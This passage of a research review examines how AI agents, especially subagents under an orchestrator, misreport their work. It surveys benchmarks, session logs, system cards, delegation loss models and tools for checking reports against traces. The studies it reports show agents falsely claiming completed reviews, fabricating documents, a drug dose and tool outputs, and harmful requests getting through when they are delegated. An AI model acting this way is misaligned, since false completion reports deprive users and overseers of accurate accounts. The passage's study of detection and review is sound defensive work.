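Using a model as judge is less of a concern for the total number of misleading reports than for the split between types. The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or just kept quiet, and both count as misleading. Consistent verdicts could still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake eight times. The 67.9% figure doesn't depend on the judge.

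Other features of the design make the figures too low. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines. One GPT-5.6-sol agent read 57% of the lines in the proof collection and said it had read all 240 proofs, and the benchmark counted its review as complete. Agents that suspected they were being tested may also have reported more carefully than they would in ordinary use.

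A model's results can also depend on which company hosts it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the defects when one company hosted it and 42% when another did.

### When the task is impossible

An agent in OverclaimBench could always have finished the review. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete as instructed, and checked whether the agents said so. They tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 tasks of five types. GPT-5 judged the responses and accepted a guess or a made-up document as honest if the agent disclosed this.

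| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answered without reporting the problem | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Answered from the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the document | Didn't report the failure | 72.1% |
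| The document to download doesn't exist | Didn't report the failure | 60.7% |

The averages combine widely different rates. With the broken reading tool, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of tasks and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. In the two download tasks, agents wrote the document themselves and passed it off as the real one 22.3% of the time when they lacked the tool and 45.0% of the time when the document didn't exist. In another case, an agent looked for a dose of the drug Xarelto, recorded that it had found none, then picked a number and gave a plausible explanation for it.

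The agent had something to disclose in all of these tasks, so the rates are more comparable to the 80.4% of incomplete reviews than to a share of all reviews.

Ordinary formatting instructions made the problem worse. Many of the prompts required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An orchestrator can combine results more easily if its subagents all fill in the same form, but if the form has no space for "could not open the file", a subagent may be more likely to give an answer instead. Telling agents to report problems and not to guess also helped a good deal, but between 25% and 50% of failures still went unreported.

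### What users notice

Laboratory tests can't show how often people run into false reports in their own work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined logs of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and kept 16,118. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes. Typically it said that an upload, a test or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

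That is a share of objections, not of sessions, and amounts to about 3,640 episodes. These episodes affected no more than 18% of sessions, and fewer if some sessions had several.

On the other hand, the logs contain only the false reports that a developer noticed and complained about. The user in the 40-file review, for example, would not have complained. The developers also chose to make their logs public, so they may not be typical. And because Tang and colleagues combined the output of subagents and the main agent, their figures can't show whether delegation made false reports more or less common.

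Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting grew as a share of all episodes. This doesn't mean that false reports became more common, because episodes of every kind became rarer relative to the number of messages developers sent. The growth in share is also uncertain, since it wasn't statistically significant for code-editor agents alone or for command-line agents alone. Misreporting made up more of the episodes on the command line (26.7%) than in editors (20.4%), so the overall rise may partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions.

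The Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected show a similar pattern among a different group of users. The posts described 6,623 failures, and in 679 of them (10.3%), the agent's account of its actions didn't match what it had done. This mismatch was the fourth most common of the 23 categories, behind continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected procedure (11.5%). In one case, a user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting that it had changed it. Including false statements about the agent's tools, its sources or the state of its files raises the share of failures to 17.3%. In a further 4.5%, the agent stopped before the task was complete, and in 0.6% it delegated to subagents beyond what the user had authorised.

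These percentages depend on what people choose to post about. When participants in the user study saw examples of the failures, the share who had experienced each one was almost unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). Asking people to recall failures is no better a guide. Of the 16 participants who rated excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure.

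### What developers have found in their own models

Developers can examine far more of a model's work than outside researchers can. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes the behaviour of the orchestrator in the 40-file review almost exactly. Anthropic had asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic called Mythos 5's review broadly reasonable and said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future assessments. The card is evidence that the problem exists, but it gives no rate for the behaviour, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

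The card also describes false reports by Opus 5 about its own work. In an automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes, Anthropic found some in which the model had made up file contents or the output of programs it hadn't run. In one episode, the model guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube, then told the user that only this option kept the diagonal lines consistent at the edges. Some outside testers complained that the model did less than they had asked.

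When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found seriously misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. This is consistent with Opus 5's 59% score in OverclaimBench, which covers only reviews with a gap to disclose. Most everyday outputs have no comparable gap. The monitoring figure also includes only serious cases that the monitor caught.

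Some evidence suggests that reporting is improving. Anthropic measured a substantial improvement in how readily Opus 5 disclosed its own bad or lazy behaviour, and the model had the lowest misleading share of the 12 models in OverclaimBench. Anthropic says in the later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that this model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Anthropic's two findings compare Claude models with each other, so they indicate the direction of change but not how often false claims still occur.

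Progress on one kind of false report may not carry over to another. Because o3 had made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always reported the problem when a document didn't exist, but it did not report a broken reading tool in 62.5% of tasks. In OverclaimBench, where the work was possible but long, the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

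### One rate or two?

The figures are easier to compare if the chance of a misleading report is split into two parts, the chance that the agent leaves something undone and the chance that it hides this if it does:

P(misleading report) = P(gap) × P(hidden, given a gap)

For OverclaimBench, this is 67.9% × 80.4%, or about 55% of all reviews. The tests with impossible tasks set the first rate to 100% and measure only the second. The coding logs and Reddit posts measure neither, because they leave out the jobs that went well and the gaps that nobody noticed.

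How often subagents leave work undone probably varies widely from task to task. Suppose an orchestrator hands out short, easy reviews and only 5% of its subagents leave a file unread. If they hide the gap as often as agents did in OverclaimBench, about 4% of the reports it receives will be misleading. The orchestrator could then reasonably trust most reports, but it couldn't count on subagents to tell it when they had left a file unread.

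## Does each extra layer of delegation add to the loss?

In the 40-file review, the user's request passes through two handovers before any agent opens a file, one to the orchestrator and one to the subagents. If each handover loses something, a longer chain should lose more, but the extra layer may also let the system get through more work. Smyth and colleagues found that agents read more of the material and reported more of the defects when they had to use subagents.

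### A fixed loss at each handover

The simplest model assumes that every handover keeps the same share, 1 − ε, of what the principal intended. After k handovers,

share lost = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this formula to chains of AI agents. With ε at 0.03, which is assumed rather than measured, a chain loses 14.1% of the original intent after five handovers and 26.3% after ten. At that rate, the 40-file review would lose 5.9%. The deepest chain that Claude Code allows by default has four handovers, counting the user's own, and would lose 11.5%.

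The idea goes back to Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), an attempt to explain why firms don't grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies. A firm with n levels has n − 1 handovers, so it loses 1 − α^(n−1) of the intentions at the top, which is the same formula with different letters. He drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a line. In one, 18 people in turn copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last version was recognisably a cat.

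Williamson thought this loss would occur even if subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted, and would be worse if they didn't, according to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), which quotes him at length. He also saw a second source of loss, which is that a top manager who is already fully occupied can take in information about a new division only by giving up detail about the old ones. An orchestrator with a limited context window is in the same position.

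A taller firm can still produce more, even though it loses a larger share of its work. In Williamson's model, each manager supervises s people, so another level multiplies the workforce by s and the useful output by αs. If s is 10 and α is 0.9, the firm has ten times as many workers and gets nine times as much done. Growth stops being profitable only because the wage bill rises faster than output.

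Adding levels can reduce the loss if managers are overstretched. A firm of 100 workers needs three levels, counting the workers, if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five. The taller firm has one more handover, but its managers have twice as much time for each subordinate. Which firm loses less depends on how much overstretched managers miss and how much gets garbled in each handover.

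### When later agents repair the damage

The formula assumes that losses are independent and never recovered. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend the second assumption by arguing that an instruction garbled at the first handover is unlikely to arrive correctly after the second. They reject a model by the economists Marris and Mueller in which errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain. The choice of model makes little difference for short chains. With a 3% loss at each of five handovers, the total loss is 14.1% under the formula and 15% under Marris and Mueller's model.

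Repair makes a bigger difference. If each agent also corrects a tenth of the loss already present when it receives the task, and ε is still 0.03, the loss after ten handovers is 17.3% instead of 26.3%. The loss never exceeds about 23%, however long the chain is.

Later agents in a chain can remove some errors while making the answer worse in other ways. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked unsupported and false claims through chains of three agents, where each agent refined the answer it received. The score for such claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual consistency and quality also fell slightly at each step.

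In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), groups of agents filtered out errors that arose independently, but when the agents kept reusing one another's text, errors could build up until all of them agreed on something false. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models whether each agent amplifies, weakens or corrects the errors in its input, and tests the model on six kinds of workflow. Using the model to guide the retrieval of outside documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

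An agent can repair an error only if it has something to check the error against. If an upstream agent gets a well-known date wrong, the next agent may know the right one. But an orchestrator couldn't work out from general knowledge that a subagent opened 12 files instead of 20. Results from chains in which each agent refines an answer are therefore weak evidence about chains in which agents report on work the next agent hasn't seen.

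### Counting the findings that reach the top

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) replaces the vague "share of intent" with a count of findings, such as facts in files or results of tests. A task consists of N findings. Agents at the bottom of a tree discover them, and each agent above summarises what it receives. The yield Y is the number of findings that reach the final answer.

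The chance that a summary keeps a given item depends on how many items, b, compete for space in it:

r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

A single agent that takes in all N findings keeps each one with probability C × N^(−δ), where C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as more findings arrive. Its yield is therefore C × N^(1−δ) findings.

Now suppose an orchestrator splits the work evenly, so that √N subagents handle √N findings each. A finding has to survive two summaries, each with only √N items in it. The chance of surviving both is

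C(√N)^(−δ) × C(√N)^(−δ) = C² × N^(−δ)

The split makes each summary less crowded, but the two smaller crowding penalties multiply to the same penalty as before. The only change is that C now appears twice. This contradicts a common argument for subagents, that a small, clean context window preserves information a large one would lose.

The orchestrator also has to write briefs, and a subagent may misunderstand its brief. If μ is the chance that a delegation produces what the orchestrator asked for, a tree with k tiers of agents has k summaries and k − 1 levels of briefs:

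Y = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

Rong He's estimates are C = 0.571, μ = 0.939 and δ = 0.34. Going from one tier to two multiplies the yield by Cμ, or about 0.54. A third tier brings the yield down to 29% of a single agent's, and a fourth to 15%. Of 100 findings, about 12 would reach the final answer from a single agent and about six from an orchestrator with subagents.

The formula holds N fixed, which assumes a single agent would take in everything. Agents working alone on OverclaimBench often didn't, so one effect of using subagents there was to raise N.

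### Where the three numbers come from

All three estimates come from records of existing systems. For δ, Rong He used 600 traces of a deep-research agent that searches the web and then chooses pages to read. The more links the agent already had in its context window, the less likely it was ever to use a new one. Among links that arrived with 6 to 12 chances left to open a page, the agent used 11.5% when it had few other links and 3.0% when it had more than 250. Comparing links with the same number of chances left makes it less likely that harder questions explain the pattern, and two other ways of estimating δ gave similar values.

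The estimate of C is less reliable. It comes from the 550 searches that returned a single result. A result counted as kept if the agent's next turn, including its reasoning, named the link or the distinctive words of its title, which happened 57.1% of the time. A finding therefore counted as lost even when the agent rightly ignored a useless page, as Rong He acknowledges. It also counted as lost if the agent used the information without naming the source, or returned to it several turns later. An orchestrator may also pay more attention to a report it requested than to a search result.

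OverclaimBench offers a rough comparison because its planted defects were designed to be worth reporting. Its agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines. Using 0.83 instead of 0.571, two tiers would keep about 78% of what one keeps. The second tier still adds to the loss, since C cannot exceed 1, but the size of the loss depends heavily on this one proxy.

The evidence for μ comes from a collection of failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 150 traces with expert annotators and sorted the failures into 14 modes, a scheme called MAST. The modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. The annotators agreed well (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model then applied the scheme to more than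 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. That model was 94% accurate against human labels, according to *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, a summary of the work. The agents used models such as the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind current ones.

MAST labels whole traces, and 53.3% of them showed some misalignment between agents. To estimate a rate per brief, Rong He assumed that each brief in a trace goes wrong independently with probability 1 − μ. The chance that at least one of h briefs goes wrong is then 1 − μ^h, the compounding formula again. A typical trace in ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, has 14 handovers. With μ at 0.939, the formula predicts misalignment in 59% of such traces. The observed rate across all ChatDev traces was 62%.

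MetaGPT, a similar framework, fits the formula less well. Its traces have about four handovers, for which the formula predicts misalignment in 22% of traces, but 63% showed it. Rong He accounts for this by giving each framework its own baseline of failures unrelated to the number of handovers. The estimate of μ then comes from frameworks where the number of handovers varies, and essentially from just one, Magentic-One. Failure may also cause handovers, because a run that is already going badly tends to produce more of them.

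The misalignment group also covers more than misunderstood briefs. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists one mode in which an agent's actions don't match its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. Using only the two modes closest to a failed brief, Rong He gets 0.977 for μ. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the MAST systems share an orchestrator and a workspace, and that modes such as a conversation reset don't arise when each agent has its own context. Subagents in Claude Code normally have their own contexts, so μ may be different for them. But C accounts for most of the loss in the formula, so even a perfect μ would raise the 54% only to 57%.

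### Errors that stay below

If extra tiers only lost findings, nobody should use them. Rong He's argument in their favour is that a subagent's context window disappears when its task ends, and any errors in it disappear too. The orchestrator's context lasts for the whole task, and removing an item from it is expensive, so an error that gets in tends to stay. A single agent takes in N items, each of which might be wrong. An orchestrator with k tiers takes in only N^(1/k) reports. If each item is wrong with probability e, the chance that the top context stays free of error is

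(1 − e)^(N^(1/k))

The table applies both formulas to a task with 100 findings and a 2% error rate. The last column multiplies the yield by the chance of a clean top context, the quantity Rong He maximises.

| Tiers | Findings that reach the answer | Chance that the top context is clean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.7 |

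Two tiers work best here. The best number is three for 10,000 findings and still only nine for ten quadrillion, so very deep hierarchies aren't worthwhile at any realistic size. With the error rates in real coding sessions, two tiers are best for a session of median length and three for the longest 1%.

This result depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that a subagent's report is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding is. In the example, each of the ten subagents passes on about 2.6 findings, so the orchestrator takes in about 26. If each of those has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of a clean context falls from 82% to 59%. Two tiers would still do better than one, but by a smaller margin.

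The other assumption is that a single error ruins the whole answer. Rong He concedes that this is too harsh, since one wrong fact in a long context usually doesn't make a task fail. Without any penalty for errors, the best number of tiers would always be one.

The argument also works less well for false work reports than for ordinary mistakes. If a subagent misreads a file and leaves the misreading out of its report, the error is discarded with the subagent's context. But a false claim such as "20 files reviewed" is part of the report, so it reaches the orchestrator, while the tool calls that contradict it stay in the subagent's context.

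Rong He finds that cost is a third reason to delegate. A single agent rereads its growing context at every step, so its bill rises faster than the number of findings. For the same spending, an orchestrator with subagents can investigate more, and from about 403 findings upward it delivers more of them than a single agent would. Most tasks are far smaller. Across 7,244 sessions, the median session took in 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex, and 7.8% of sessions used a subagent. The cost model implies that between 0.7% and 11.3% should have, depending on the values chosen for its constants.

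### Refusals that weaken on the way down

Passing instructions down a chain can remove detail, and it may also weaken a model's refusals. If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, a system that carries one out has produced an agency loss, measured by the developer's values. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals survive delegation. The researchers gave 49 harmful requests to six models, first to a single agent and then to a delegating agent that could pass work to a subordinate running on the same model. The subordinate saw only the instruction it received, not the original request. The table shows the share of requests that each arrangement carried out in full.

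| Model | Single agent | With a subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

The two arrangements also differed in pressure to perform. The delegating agent's instructions applied it, for example with a deadline, and the single agent's did not. When Ying and colleagues removed the pressure, DeepSeek's rate under delegation fell to 46.9%. DeepSeek carried out 15 of the 49 requests alone, 23 with a subordinate, and 38 with a subordinate and pressure. Most of the rise therefore came from the pressure or from its combination with delegation, and the remaining gap of eight requests is small enough that chance could explain a good part of it. GPT-5's rate hardly changed without the pressure (40.8%).

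The two columns also measure slightly different things. For the single agent, the researchers counted requests carried out in full. For the pair, they counted cases in which the subordinate fully carried out the instruction it received, from which the delegating agent had sometimes removed the harmful part. GPT-5 passed on a harmful instruction in only 2.0% of cases, yet its subordinate fully carried out the instruction it received in 36.7%. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that the removal was often incomplete, but some of those cases may have been harmless work.

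Claude's result shows how an extra layer can reduce the loss. A harmful request has to get past two agents, and either can refuse. If each agent independently let through 20.4% of requests, the pair would let through 4.2%, almost exactly the measured rate. With so few requests, the match may be luck. With DeepSeek, adding a second agent made the first less likely to refuse outright. It refused 10.2% of requests, compared with 40.8% when the same model worked alone.

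### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

All the compounding models treat what happens at one handover as unrelated to what happens at the next. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986), Tirole argues that this misses the distinctive feature of a hierarchy, which is that two of the three parties can form a coalition against the third.

In his example, a worker makes parts, a production engineer inspects a sample, and the owner sees only the engineer's report. If the owner can observe every payment among the three, she can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which gives him no reason to lie, and tying the worker's pay to the report. This works as well as if she had inspected the parts herself.

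Now suppose the worker and engineer can make deals the owner can't see, and the worker gets a $100 bonus unless the engineer reports a bad sample. When the sample is bad, the worker can offer the engineer $30 to report a good one. The engineer gains $30, the worker keeps $70, and the owner pays a bonus for faulty parts. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner observes only delivery, the reports of the engineer she hired to reduce hidden action become worthless, and she would do better not to employ him.

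Tirole thought most such favours did not involve money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with the employees, and that it was very hard to get the foremen to share information about their workshops. Tirole also suggested that organisations use outside consultants and move officials around because long relationships make coalitions easier to sustain.

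Subagents normally start each task afresh, so they have little chance to trade favours with an orchestrator, but the two may mislead the user without any deal. If training has taught both to produce work that looks finished, both have reason to claim full coverage. An orchestrator that reported a subagent's eight unread files would have to admit that its own review was incomplete. The user would get the same false report as if the two had colluded, and separating them wouldn't help.

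### Does a reviewing agent catch errors from upstream?

Developers often add an agent whose only job is to check the others. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured what such a reviewer achieves. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Three reviewers each judged all 100 solutions, and the model that wrote them got one chance to revise each solution a reviewer rejected.

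| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| A mid-sized model from another family | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| A weak model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The model was good at spotting its own errors, though it might be expected to miss the same things when reviewing as when solving. It also rejected a third of its correct answers. It usually kept those answers anyway, but the three correct answers it changed all became wrong. The reviewer from another model family rejected fewer than half as many solutions and repaired more of them, 12 against nine. The weak reviewer doubled the number of tokens and changed no answers.

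The experiment used only one model of each kind, so it can't show whether the outside reviewer did better because it came from another family or because it was, for some other reason, better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference in final accuracy between outside review and self-review could also be due to chance. Mathematics is also well suited to review, because the problem contains everything needed to check an answer.

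In longer tasks, agents often have evidence of an error and don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents didn't mention the contradiction in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

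An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an orchestrator noticed that the agents were stuck in a loop and changed the next step, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. Delegation also introduced errors. In one system, where a manager assembles a team of experts, a fifth of the failed runs went wrong from the start, mostly because the manager gave the team a garbled or different task. Even if the team completed that task correctly, the result could fail to meet the user's request.

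These figures make agents look worse at catching errors than they are. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, and a run in which an agent noticed and fixed an error would probably have succeeded and been left out. The labels also came from a language model, and no human checked them. The study is better evidence of what goes wrong when checking fails. Among 44 runs where a checker approved something wrong, the original fault was a poor decision in 16, an invented fact in 16 and a corrupted handover in six. A checker would have needed different evidence to catch each kind of fault.

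Other tests of reviewers give similarly mixed results. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that the best of several AI systems for reviewing scientific papers mentioned a planted error in 27% of 115 papers. The system had identified some of the missed errors in its working log but left them out of the review. In a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents in one pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence.

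### Would several reviewers be better than one?

If reviewers make mistakes independently, adding more of them quickly reduces the number of errors that get through. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would both miss only 4%. If they always miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

Measurements of how much models' errors overlap seem to conflict. *Pramana* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong agreed about 60% of the time, and more often if they came from the same family. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers of other agents' work and found that, on average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding tasks.

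The first study takes questions that both models got wrong and measures how often they gave the same wrong answer. The second measures how often both models get the same items wrong, which matters more for a team of reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and that of the errors at least one of them misses, both miss 20%. Together they would miss about 6.7% of errors. That is worse than the 4% for independent reviewers but much better than the 20% one reviewer would miss alone, so a second reviewer would be worth having if its checks don't take too many resources.

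Those figures are for checkers that can see the evidence. Reviewers can also fail together because they all read the same incomplete account, and choosing models from different families doesn't prevent this. Three reviewers from different families would all approve the second subagent's report if they saw nothing else. Darapaneni and colleagues ask who should monitor a monitor that is itself an agent, and conclude that at least one agent in a chain has to check against an independent source.

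## Can the record of what agents did reveal the gap?

Reviewers who see only the second subagent's report will approve it, no matter how many there are. The trace is a better source because the software writes it while the subagent works, and it includes every file the subagent opened. But a trace can have hundreds of entries, and someone has to work out which ones are relevant to a particular sentence in the report.

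### Checking a report claim by claim

A checker splits the report into separate claims and compares each one with the evidence that would settle it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) defines three verdicts for claims that every action of some kind met a stated rule. Such a claim is contradicted if the records establish a single exception. It is supported only if the records cover every relevant action and each one conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the checker should name the missing record.

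Zhao and colleagues want people to agree beforehand on the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes those records. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check against a log. "20 files reviewed" is also too vague, because "reviewed" could mean anything from opening a file to studying every line. The orchestrator could set a minimum, for example that some of the file's contents must have reached the subagent. The table applies that minimum to three claims the second subagent might have made.

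| Claim | Evidence needed | What the trace contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I reviewed all 20 files | Contents of all 20 files | Contents of 12 files | Contradicted |
| The login code stores passwords unencrypted | The lines that store them | Those lines, which do this | Supported |
| The other 19 files have no serious faults | A sound examination of all 19 | Contents of 11 of them | Undecidable |

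The first verdict depends on something being absent from the trace, so it is only as reliable as the trace is complete. The orchestrator should also search for file contents instead of file names, as Smyth and colleagues did in OverclaimBench, because a subagent can read many files with one command that doesn't name each of them. To check the orchestrator's claim that the review covered 40 files, the user needs the subagents' traces, because the orchestrator's own trace contains only two reports whose file counts add up to 40.

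Checkers can reasonably disagree about the third claim. The subagent said more than it could know, but the eight unread files may have no faults. Zhao and colleagues' rule leaves the claim undecidable, while a stricter checker would object to any claim that goes beyond the evidence.

### False claims in real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or do not fully support it. This stricter standard covers more claims than the term "overclaim", which applies only when the agent's own trace contradicts the claim.

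They started with cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting in logs of real coding sessions. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This gave them 395 claims. They could classify 339 of these, but for the other 56 they couldn't tell from the records what state the work was in.

| Category | What was wrong with the claim | Claims |
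|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (235 claims, 69.3%) | A required part of the work was missing | 110 |
| | The code didn't handle a condition it was supposed to | 71 |
| | An edit or limited check didn't prove that the result worked | 56 |
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Wrong result of a check | 21 |
| | Wrong account of an action | 13 |
| | Wrong number | 11 |
| Faulty explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Unproven cause | 25 |
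| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Work credited to the wrong object | 13 |
| | Work credited to the wrong version | 12 |
| | Information credited to the wrong source | 3 |

(Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the counts add up to more than 339.)

Many of the false claims came after real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another ran a tool that looks for errors in code, kept only the output line that gave the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." A checker who only confirmed that the tests or the tool had run would have accepted both reports. The checker also has to confirm that the evidence concerns the right version, in the right place, under the right conditions.

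These cases include only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so the proportions may differ among errors that nobody caught. *AgentSWE* (2026) gives some independent support for concentrating on claims of success. In its tasks where coding agents had to create or improve other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of them claims of completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

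To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100. A single wrong detail was enough for a report to count, and the reports used to test their detector averaged nearly six claims that the annotators could judge faithful or unfaithful, so the 37.24% is not an estimate of how many reports hid unfinished work.

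When a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a minority of long cases raised the averages. The minutes cover the agent's responses and tool calls, but not the user's reading and thinking time. They also include repairing or finishing the work, some of which would have been necessary even if the report had been accurate. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though the broken software may have annoyed them as much as the false report did.

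### Automating the check

Yang and colleagues then used their categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It requires the complete report and the relevant part of the trace that precedes it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the trace, and gives a verdict on each, with evidence and reasons. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

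They scored both methods by macro-F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it flags. F1 combines them so that a detector needs both to score well:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector identified unfaithful claims with 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall, for an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. The average of the two, macro-F1, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline.

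Macro-F1 gives both kinds of claim equal weight, even though faithful ones were about four times as common. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 79% of the claims correctly but have a macro-F1 of only 44%.

The published percentages imply the following counts for the 2,356 claims in the test.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (out of 484) | 421 | 289 |
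| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms (out of 1,872 faithful claims) | 42 | 78 |

In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the discrepancy and the baseline didn't. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, which the command normally does, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

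The alarms would be less useful to an orchestrator with more accurate subagents. About a fifth of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If only 2% were unfaithful and FaithDetector made errors at the same rates, 44% of its alarms would be correct.

Yang and colleagues don't report what FaithDetector costs to run. It uses a powerful model and may have to work through a long trace, so checking every report could be expensive. A short program is enough to check simple claims, such as how many files a subagent opened.

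The 93.06% also covers only claims the annotators could decide. It doesn't show how FaithDetector handles claims the records can't settle, or how many unfaithful claims the annotators overlooked. Because FaithDetector differs from the baseline in several ways, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the categories.

### Why judges fall for confident wording

Language models have done much worse as judges in other studies. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether, for example, a refund had gone through. Five models read a sample of the conversations and tried to tell false claims of success from real successes. Advani scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5,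 and no model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

The judges treated confident final messages, such as "your refund has been processed", as evidence of success, whether or not the agent had succeeded. When Advani removed the agent's final message, the score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 0.576 to 0.640.

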